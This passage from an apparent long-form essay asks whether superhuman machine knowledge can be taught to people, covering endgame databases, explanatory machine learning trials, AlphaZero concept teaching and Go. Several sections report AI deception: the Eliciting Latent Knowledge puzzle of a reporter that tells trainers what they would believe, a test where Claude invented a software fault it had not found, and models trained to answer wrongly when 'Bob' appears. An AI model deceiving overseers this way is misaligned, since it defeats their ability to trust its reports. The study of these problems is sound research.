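Figures above 100% mean that Gemma went further than the examples. The descriptions did nearly as well as the words they described, which is good evidence that a model can sometimes state what it has picked up from examples alone. The habit of saying "like" was an exception. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" a lot while filling in the questionnaire but never gave this as the meaning of the word it was describing, much as Stanley's boxer could act out his style but not describe it.

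But the test measures whether a description works on a machine, and the same description may mean nothing to a person. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Nobody would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, yet asking for one cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People also already had all seven ideas. The same study trained a word for a more alien idea, answers that a stronger model would find more probable. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time when it was shown a few examples. Nobody tested whether people could learn the idea.

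### What would make a model report truthfully?

A model could be able to put what it knows into words and still tell people something else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how this might happen in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Suppose people train a model to predict what Alice will say next, and check its predictions. To predict well, the model may keep track of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can check what it tells them about her thoughts, so they can train it only to give answers that seem right to them. Christiano calls such information inaccessible unless training on questions that people can check happens to produce honest answers to the ones they can't.

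The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, developed this into a puzzle in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its designers add a reporter, a network that takes in the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. It could learn either to translate what the system knows or to work out what a person watching the camera would believe:

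| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Plain theft | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Thief puts a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people know the truth, so they get the same training score. Their answers differ only where people are fooled, and there the trainers would mark the honest answer as a mistake. Giving the trainers better instruments helps in some cases, but a reporter could then learn to imitate people who have those instruments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring reporters that are simpler or need less computation, but for each such idea they described a conceivable system in which training would still favour the imitator.

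*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a method that works even in the worst case, and one reply is that the worst case may be rare. In the report's example, the system already knows where a diamond is, so learning to report this might be easier than learning to simulate a person's beliefs. This is plausible when the system's ideas resemble human ones, but much less so when translating them takes a lot of work. A system that has read a great deal of human writing may also already be good at predicting what people believe, which would make simulation easier to learn.

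Another reply is to look for the knowledge without relying on human answers. Burns and colleagues (2023) searched a language model's activity for a direction that is consistent in the way truth is, so that if a statement comes out as probably true, its negation comes out as probably false. They found directions that tracked correct answers fairly well, but properties other than truth can also be consistent in this way. When Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method could find a direction that tracked her opinion instead.

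Mallen and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question, then trained a simple formula to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The formula recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when Bob appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew all the right answers.

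The word lists can also reveal a model's deception. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in some software, then invented one. "Panic" appeared on its list as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its text showed any sign of deception. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised bad behaviour might not show up on the list, just as Spanish grammar didn't depend on it.

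The vault puzzle leaves out a simpler way to check explanations of superhuman skills, which is to measure whether they improve people's performance. If a machine's explanation of a chess plan is wrong, pupils who follow it will not win more games, however convincing it sounds. Anyone can score the games without understanding the plan. The puzzle is most serious for claims that people cannot check against a measurable result.

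### A true report can be a poor lesson

Claude incorrectly explained how it had added 36 and 59, but a child who followed its explanation would get 95 and would get the next sum right too. An accurate explanation of the two paths Claude used would be a strange way to teach arithmetic.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They argue that a new word is useful only if the idea behind it falls within that range. This is one reason why Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters as pupils for their AlphaZero study. An explanation can also have the wrong level of detail for everyone. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is too vague to help anyone choose a move, and a list of the network's weights is too detailed to help anyone. The model would have to judge the right level for each listener.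 None of these experiments measured whether people could do anything new after reading a model's account of its own skill.

### Which failures resemble tacit knowledge?

Claude's wrong account of how it adds closely resembles the fielders' wrong accounts of how they catch. In both cases the performance was good, and outsiders wrote down the real method in a few lines. The character count is more like the steps that surgeons left out until an interviewer asked, because the knowledge was available when the right question was asked.

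Researchers can inspect Claude's internal workings but not a fielder's, and Lindsey and colleagues still got no satisfying insight from most of the prompts they tried. Claude's workings are large and tangled, so the difficulty is the length of the explanation, even if Claude itself can't explain them any more than a fielder can explain how he catches a ball.

When a reporter imitates human beliefs, the system has the information in a form the reporter could use, but people receive something else. This is different from tacit knowledge. Collins's nearest case is the Canadian laser laboratory that deliberately withheld information, whereas a reporter could mislead people simply because its trainers marked honest answers wrong. Skilled people usually become easier to question as the questioner learns more, but with a reporter trained on human judgements, the risk of being misled grows as the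 machine's knowledge moves further beyond what its trainers can check.

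## What did people learn from perfect endgame databases and machine-written rules?

The answers in an endgame database are always correct, but they come without explanations. In the 1980s, Donald Michie and his colleagues used these databases to study how much a person could learn from perfect answers, and whether programs could turn the answers into rules that people could use.

### Roycroft against the database

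In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. It looked up its moves in a table of four million positions, as Michie (1985) recounts in *Human Window on the World*. Players had thought this an easy win for the queen. But when the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against the program, he failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

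The endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight was a harder test because players had no reliable method to study. An 1851 book described a defence for the knight, and players believed it would hold until Thompson's database showed that the bishops could break it.

John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, was the pupil in an experiment he described in the article "Expert Against Oracle". He first studied the ending without access to the database. In 1985 he played ten positions against it and won eight. By a crude measure, perfect play needed only 38% as many moves as he took. At that rate, a win that needs 40 moves takes about 105, and the opponent would have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule long before then.

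Roycroft had therefore learned to win most of the time, though by a very roundabout route, in an ending that nobody could have taught him. Because he was a specialist working alone, the result doesn't yet show what the database could teach.

The second stage was meant to show that by giving Roycroft unlimited access to the database and then testing him again. This would have tested premise 4 directly, since he could have studied as many correct examples as he liked without any explanation. It is unclear whether the second test took place, and no score from it seems to have been published, although Michie and Bratko's 1987 paper *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* covers the same ending. Without that score, Roycroft's case does not prove that humans cannot learn the ending.

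He did much better with king and rook against king and knight, where the longest win takes 27 moves and his tested play was move-perfect. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, Niblett (1982) built a database for this ending and found, against his expectations, that correct play is hard even for chess masters. With enough study, a person could evidently learn to play it without the errors that strong players make.

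### Rules that players could not read

Niblett's thesis also describes attempts to write such skill down. Ivan Bratko, who worked with Michie, had drawn up a table of advice for the side with the knight. Each rule covers a type of position and says which goals to pursue and what to keep safe meanwhile. Niblett checked the table against the database and found errors, and Bratko's second version was wrong too. Niblett concluded that trying to make such a table correct produces something hard to modify and understand. He did better with the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, using a layered set of rules that he could prove correct.

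Roycroft could play the rook-against-knight ending perfectly, but his contemporaries could not write a correct and readable set of rules for one side of it. This fits Ryle's view that skill doesn't consist in following stated rules, and it is slight evidence that practice can teach what statements have not.

Other researchers had programs write the rules. For several chess endings, early programs learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. The trees classified positions well but were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them, according to Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton later had a program learn rules for optimal play, limiting the definition of each idea to about seven clauses, a number taken from Miller's work on memory. Their rules covered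 only positions within a move or two of the end.

In 2009 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko tried a different approach with the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which every textbook covers but many players get wrong. Their program learned from the database, and when it misjudged a position, a strong chess player explained the correct answer in his own terms. The program then had to use that explanation in its rules. This produced a list of goals, in order of preference, that was suitable for teaching. Like the textbook method with the rook, it wins but doesn't always take the shortest path. Chess teachers approved of the material, though better results by pupils would have been stronger evidence.

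The approach worked because a chess player already had ideas for describing the ending, but nobody had such ideas for king and two bishops against king and knight. Michie's group called such subjects ultra-complex, meaning that experts had no effective concepts for them and perhaps could not construct any. The group hoped that machines would find the concepts and then teach them to people.

### The human window

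Michie thought a rule can be useless to people because it requires either too much memory or too much calculation. In the bishops ending, the table is too long to learn, and the short program that generates it is too slow to run by hand. Michie's human window is the range between these extremes.

In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the computer scientists Maarten van Emden and André Vellino consider a test of intelligence restricted to playing one chess ending. They argue that Searle's Chinese room objection applies to this narrow test, because a program could pass by looking everything up. They suggest that the human window offers a hint about what a machine's internal representation would have to be like for us to consider it equivalent to human thought.

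Michie also wanted machine learning to aim at the window. Researchers usually judged a learning program by whether its stored information became more accurate, larger, or cheaper and faster to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added that its user should be able to understand it. He later turned this into three criteria:

- A weak learner gets better at its task from data.
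- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that people can inspect.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, so that they perform measurably better than people who only studied the examples.

By these criteria AlphaZero is a weak learner, although it plays superhuman chess. The programs that wrote unreadable decision trees count as strong learners, which shows why Michie needed a third criterion.

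In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show that a machine can meet it. Their program learned a concept that, like "grandparent", is defined by a chain of other relations. Participants who saw only examples could not work out the concept, but those who read the program's definition could apply it correctly to new cases. As with the network strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people could easily learn the idea once shown it, even though it was hard to discover.

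### An explanation that helped and one that harmed

Ai and colleagues studied when a machine's explanations help and when they do harm. They first tested noughts and crosses with London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well, and the researchers thought the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond to the nine squares, and each winning line corresponds to an island or a resource, so the same strategy wins both games.

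A program called MIPlain learned to win by playing, and wrote its strategy as logical rules. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. He can block only one of them.
- To win in three, move so that you have exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and this must leave you a position that you can win in two.

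Ai and colleagues taught 90 online participants what a pair is. The participants then chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, one group saw MIPlain's rules applied to each position in words and pictures, while the other saw only which move was right. The researchers analysed the 58 participants who had started with middling scores, 29 in each group.

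| Type of position | Clauses in the rule | Possible rules of that length | Saves work compared with searching? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | 32 | No | None detected |
| Win in two | 2 | 1,024 | Yes | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | 34 billion | Yes | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the explanation really had no effect.

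To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues formalized Michie's idea as the cognitive window, which has two bounds. The first concerns learning a rule. They suppose that people learn by searching through the possible rules, and that an explanation does harm if there are too many to search. Each clause follows one of *m* templates and fills up to 1 + *j* places with any of *p* basic ideas, so there are *m*ⁿ*p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ possible rules with *n* clauses. With four templates, two ideas and three places, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for one clause and 32ⁿ for *n*. Judging by how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing, Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four, or about a million possible rules, for a group of students.

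The second bound is on the effort of using a rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person must handle while applying it. They predict that a rule helps only if applying it takes less effort than working out the answer from the rules of the game. In a position that can be won in two moves, five squares are empty, so a player who searches has to consider five moves with four replies to each, then look for a win after every reply. Someone who knows the rule only has to count pairs after each of the five moves. In a position that can be won in one move, following the rule means doing what players would have done anyway.

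The two bounds fit the results but have not been rigorously tested. Ai and colleagues estimated the first bound from the same participants whose results it explains, and only one of the three rules exceeded it. They found no significant effects among the students, but only nine students entered the main analysis, seven with explanations and two without. They call their results preliminary.

Participants also made correct moves that they could not explain well. Ai and colleagues asked 30 of the online participants to explain some of their moves in writing, mostly ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. Nobody explained well how to win in three, yet about half of the moves they were explaining in those positions were correct.

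The clause count also depends on how the strategy is written. In English, the rule for winning in three fits in a sentence that most adults could follow: make a threat that your opponent must block, so that your next move makes two threats at once. The harm may therefore have come from explaining the program's logic step by step rather than from the difficulty of the idea.

### Teaching merging before sorting

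If long rules do harm, a teacher could introduce their parts first. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) using merge sort, an efficient sorting method. Merging combines two sorted lists into one. To merge 2, 5 with 4, 6, you compare the first items and take the 2, compare 5 with 4 and take the 4, then compare 5 with 6 and take the 5, which leaves the 6. To sort a longer list, you merge single items into pairs, then pairs into fours, until the whole list is in order. A program that already had a rule for merging needed three clauses to describe sorting, while one without it needed five.

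Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. In each half, some saw explanations of merging that came from a program's rules. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored close to average on a reasoning test, in groups of 19 or 20.

People who learned merging before sorting were better at sorting in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because the program's rule was no easier to apply than the most basic method. The benefit of learning merging first fits the idea that people can handle a complicated skill once they have learned its parts as chunks. But the people who learned sorting first did the merging exercises between their sorting practice and the final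 test, so forgetting may explain some of the difference.

The researchers also compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled sorting by merging rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test. With explanations, it rose only from 0% to 2.5%, while the share resembling quick sort, another efficient method, rose by about six percentage points. Ai and colleagues see such shifts as evidence that explanations help people adapt their strategies. But the numbers are small, since 10% of 160 attempts is 16, which two people could have produced.

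### Explanations written by language models

In all these trials, experts worded the explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, aiming to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

Suppose one of eight gates in an electrical circuit is broken. A test that splits the gates four and four always rules out four of them, which provides one bit of information. A test that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits on average, because it usually rules out only one gate. The best test is the one that splits the possibilities most evenly, and the same is true when looking for a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list.

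A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Two coding language models translated the rules into plain English, and a third model condensed the translations into an explanation. Three models acting as judges rated the resulting explanations above those a model had written without the translations. For the Island Game and the sorting task, the judges also rated them above the experts' original explanations, which they marked as lacking context and depth.

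The researchers made the final choice themselves, and for one of the three lessons they had to reject other high-scoring explanations that contained a critical error.

They then recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Everyone practised on circuits with visual feedback. Forty people got no explanations, 62 got the ones from the language models, and 42 got short ones written by experts. The test had 15 problems involving circuits, pipes or lists. For each problem, people chose the first check to make and were scored on how much information it would provide. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

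A later search through the data found that, among the 56 participants who did best on their first trial, those given the experts' explanations beat those given none by about one standard deviation on circuits. They beat those given the language models' explanations by nearly as much. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over practice alone. The experts' advantage needs testing in a new trial, because researchers who divide participants in several ways after the main test has failed will often find a difference somewhere. Ai and colleagues think the experts' explanations worked because they were brief and kept to the central rule, while the models' were well organised but wordy.

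DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the explanations, and newer models may write better lessons. The trial gives a reason not to trust ratings from people or other models as evidence that the lessons are better.

### What the successful lessons had in common

The explanations that helped were short and saved the learner work. The Island Game rule for winning in two let players count instead of search, and the definition in the 2018 experiment spared learners from having to find the concept themselves. Explanations made no difference when the learner's own method took just as little effort. The helpful explanations also relied on ideas learners already had, such as the pair, which everyone had learned before the first test. Guid and colleagues got teachable rules from a database by building in such ideas from the start.

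The pupil's initial skill probably matters too, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the circuit trial, only those who started with more skill seemed to benefit, and in the noughts and crosses trials, many adults were already too good to gain much.

All the trials of machine-written rules used brief lessons and tasks that the researchers could already do perfectly. They therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how to word an explanation, but very little about whether superhuman knowledge can be taught. Their failures are also no evidence of a permanent limit on what people can learn. For example, the rule for winning in three moves harmed people's play in a disguised form of noughts and crosses, a game that many children learn to play perfectly.

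Roycroft's experiment had the opposite strengths. He faced a superhuman opponent and studied seriously, but he was the only subject, and the half of the trial that could have shown what he learned from the database has no known result. Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches by writing short rules for the bishops ending and measuring whether players who learn them win faster.

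## What have chess and Go players learned from stronger machines?

Professional chess and Go players have had superhuman programs at home for years. The most direct experiment on what such players can learn is the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues, which involved four players who were among the best in the world at chess. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas, discarded most of them, and taught the players some of the rest by example.

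### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues represented each idea as a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity. The vector is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the idea.

They found the weights by comparing lines of play. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a line that it prefers and others that it rejects. If an idea explains the preference, its score should be higher along the preferred line. Suppose a layer had only three units. Over the next two moves, their activity is 5, 2, 7 and then 6, 1, 7 along the preferred line, and 3, 2, 8 and then 4, 3, 7 along a rejected line. The weights 1, 0, 0 fit because they give the preferred line scores of 5 and 6, which are higher than the rejected line's 3 and 4.

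One of the layers studied has 16,384 units, so a huge number of sets of weights would fit. The method picks the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. The condition as printed would also accept all zeros, so the real calculation must require some margin. The method also adds rejected lines that branch off at later moves, because each extra comparison rules out some accidental fits. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

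The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), describes a test on ideas that people already have names for. Vectors for which pieces are on the board gave the right ordering in 99% of positions not used to find them. The figure was 92% for a set of themed strategy puzzles and 76% for parts of the Stockfish program's formula. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme.

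The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training by using only positions in which two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61 points in 100 games against the weaker one.

### Why they discarded 97.6% of the candidates

Many of the vectors were useless. Some represented familiar ideas, and others fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each idea could help another network learn.

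The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each candidate idea, the researchers chose the latest saved version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the idea's test positions, so that it still had something to learn. They trained this pupil to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities in some positions that showed the idea, then tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Pupils improved much more when trained on positions that showed the idea, even when they were tested on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a pupil could reach a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

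This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. No person ever saw the discarded candidates, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn. Schut and colleagues attribute it to the rule for choosing a pupil, not to the results of the lessons. That suggests most candidates dropped out because every saved version already played the moves too often to qualify as a pupil, though the paper doesn't break the number down.

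The filter limits how far the results with people extend, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that had already proved easy for a network to learn. The search could also find only ideas that a weighted sum can capture.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining candidates were new to humans. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept vector if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones could, regardless of how many directions the researchers used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

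The novelty test is the weaker of the two filters. Recorded games show only some of what grandmasters know. The network may also represent its own games in more detail than theirs simply because it trained on them.

### What the grandmasters learned

The preprint names the four pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them studied three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea in each phase:

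1. They solved puzzles without help, which set a baseline.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles built on the same ideas.

Nobody gave them a name or a description for any idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version gives counts where the preprint gives percentages:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Preprint |
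|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The preprint and the journal version agree except in the last row. The journal gives seven out of 15, which is 47%, but the gain it reports, 6 percentage points, fits seven out of 16, as does the preprint's 44%. In total, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51 or 52, depending on the last row.

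They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but the smallest standard error these counts and that average allow is about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error implies. If the lessons did nothing and each of the ten ideas that changed was equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up about 5% of the time.

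One grandmaster went from zero out of four to two out of four on puzzles about an idea that combines improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. The queen sacrifice described earlier is an example of this idea. In another of its puzzles, White's king stands near the left edge of the board. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that keeps an enemy knight out of the centre and prepares to advance one of the pawns in front of White's king. Chess teachers tell pupils not to move those pawns. The grandmaster had wanted to advance on the other side of the board, and called the pawn push "not natural" after seeing the line. In the test, the grandmaster found a bishop move that drives an enemy rook to a passive square before White starts play elsewhere, and another that prevents a pawn advance.

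Schut and colleagues warn that their description of this idea may not capture it, and that what its examples have in common may not be obvious. If the player did learn the idea, it passed from machine to human without anyone being able to state it properly. Premise 3 would then roughly hold and premise 4 would fail, much as with the Glasgow physicists' feel for greasing a thread.

The preprint also describes a failed attempt to teach the grandmaster to value space, meaning room for one's pieces, above winning back a lost pawn. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, although not the slow follow-up behind it. After the lesson, the grandmaster rejected the right move in another puzzle because Black's rook could then defend the extra pawn. AlphaZero rates that rook as badly placed and keeps advancing a pawn on the edge of the board to break up Black's position.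 The researchers suggest that the idea may be hard and need more examples, but four puzzles are too few to rule out chance.

### What else could explain the gains

The study had no comparison group, such as grandmasters who practised on difficult puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who studied one idea and were tested on another. The players may have learned only to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for hidden moves anyway. That is fair, but a player who gets all 12 puzzles wrong and then sees 12 surprising solutions has surely learned something about the kind of puzzle being used. Training the student networks on random positions had controlled for this.

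Other features of the study may have hidden some learning. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They also had a fixed amount of time and couldn't try out their own moves to see AlphaZero's reply, as most players now do with an engine.

The study is therefore decent evidence that some superhuman chess ideas can be taught to very strong players by example. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught this way, or whether the players won more games.

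### Training with chess engines

Players were learning from AlphaZero before anyone looked for concept vectors in it. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games and identified habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. The preprint argues that studying games this way reveals only what people's own ideas prepare them to notice.

Engines can also help players improve without passing on their own knowledge. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found in *Training with AI* that chess computers helped players by standing in for scarce human training partners. But players who trained with the computers got less practice at exploiting typical human mistakes.

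### Go after AlphaGo

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explains why move 37 shocked people. It was a shoulder hit, a move that presses on an enemy stone diagonally from above. Go players learn to make it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver says the move is now a normal part of Go.

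Silver tells a similar story about joseki, the standard sequences for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human sequences during 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them for its own, which Silver says professionals now study and play. He is describing his own project's success, but Go players can easily check the claim. Joseki come up in almost every game, so even a sequence learned by heart helps in new games.

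Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

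The new moves don't prove that players were doing more than memorising, because a move can be new to the record of human games and still come from a program that the player consulted the night before. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 749,190 moves by professionals with a program's choices and found that the players' gains were largest early in the game, where home preparation helps most. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites other work consistent with this, which found that professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down, and that players converged on fewer patterns.

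### Playing with more of the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how much the parts of the board depend on each other after the opening. They use KataGo, a strong Go program, to forecast who will end up owning each point, then add a stone at a random place and see how the forecast changes for each group of stones and each disputed area. If two of them change together, they are linked, and the links are stronger when the two are close. A single number, which they call strategic tension, summarises how strongly the whole network is connected. When it is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

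Tension in professional Go games was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in 2008, about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but in 2008 Crazy Stone needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional. Professionals may still have learned from weaker programs, as chess players did, but they may equally have been changing their style for other reasons. With about 150 games in each four-year period, the data can't separate these explanations.

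Tension also doesn't measure skill. Random moves produce more of it than professional play, and it falls as amateurs improve, because beginners crowd their stones together in messy fights. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that the rise among professionals isn't just general improvement. They think professionals learned from machines to leave more of the board unresolved. If so, professionals didn't learn this by copying where tournament programs put their stones. Those programs tend to play far from the previous move and avoid contact with enemy stones, whereas professionals since 2016 have played slightly closer to the previous move and made contact more often than their predecessors.

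An appendix compares how often professionals and tournament programs make errors, defined as moves that lose more than three points compared with the best move, by KataGo's estimate. The researchers examined 200 professional games since 2016 and 200 games between programs, following each game only until one side's chance of winning first left the range from 10% to 90%. Up to that point, 4.4% of the professionals' moves were errors, against 2.1% of the programs'. Over whole games the rates were 5.0% and 21.0%, but this comparison is misleading because a program that is winning easily will give away points to play safe, and one that is losing badly will often carry on with hopeless attacks instead of resigning.

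In these close positions, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate was about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and it approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. The programs' error rate stayed low throughout. Cerioli and colleagues list complexity, tiredness and time pressure as possible reasons for the rise in professionals' errors. They also note that KataGo may favour programs built like itself.

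The appendix shows that a gap remains in the middle and late game, but it has no matching figures for professionals before 2016, so it doesn't show whether the gap used to be wider.

### An amateur beats a superhuman program

At least one person has learned from a machine how to beat a superhuman Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo searching deeply enough to be superhuman, although it plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

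The program beats KataGo by letting it build a chain of stones that loops around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo treats the chain as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick from the program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

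This meets the standard for transmission. A machine found the strategy, no human seems to have thought of using it against KataGo before, and it was simple enough for a person to learn and use. But it is knowledge about a blind spot in certain programs, not about Go in general, because a competent human opponent would see the danger and rescue the chain.

The episode is also a reason not to treat KataGo's estimates as the truth about a position, although the Go studies mostly have to. KataGo usually judges positions far better than any human, but in this kind of position a club player may be right where KataGo is wrong.

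### Is the rest of the gap knowledge or calculation?

Nobody has measured how much of the gap in playing strength people have closed by learning from machines. They can't have closed most of it, since top programs still beat every human in ordinary games of chess and Go. Even after their lessons, the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study missed about half of the puzzles.

Go programs, like chess programs, are much weaker without search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. The network alone would therefore probably have lost to Lee, but with search AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than him.

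These ratings compare the network's instant judgement with Lee's judgement and reading ahead combined, so they may overstate how much of the machine's advantage comes from calculation. Lee would play worse if he had to choose every move at a glance, and the network's instant judgement may well be better than his. A person who acquired that judgement and kept a professional's ability to read ahead could be stronger than any human so far. The network's judgement may therefore still contain a good deal of knowledge that people have not yet learned.

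Professionals' errors in Go seem to have a mixture of causes. Professionals are most accurate in the opening, where positions recur and they can learn the machine's moves in advance. They are least accurate late in close games, where the position is new and they have to work out many local sequences exactly, often short of time. Much of that difficulty looks like calculation. Middle-game errors are harder to interpret, because a player can misjudge which group is weak or misread a sequence, and an error count does not distinguish the two.

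In chess, the preprint suggests that the two are often hard to separate. AlphaZero's extra computing power can't be passed on, but ideas found with it can be. The preprint also notes that grandmasters often have sensible reasons for choosing other moves. They get tired, play against the clock and face human opponents, so they may prefer a safer move, or a complicated one that is hard for a human to answer. AlphaZero can defend a complicated position that a person would probably mishandle. A player who had learned everything AlphaZero could teach might still be right to avoid some of its moves, but those choices would count as wrong in the puzzles.

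## What evidence would settle the question?

Professional players have learned a good deal from machines but still lose to them. This could be because the rest of the machines' knowledge can't be transmitted, or because nobody has taught it well yet. Teaching an idea to one person would show that it can be transmitted. Showing that it can't be is harder, because a better lesson might succeed even after 100 pupils have failed to learn it.

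The one success has to come from learning rather than luck, though. Suppose 100 pupils learn nothing from a lesson but have a one in four chance of getting any puzzle right anyway. On a test of 12 puzzles, about five pupils will still get at least half right. High scorers should therefore take a second test with new puzzles.

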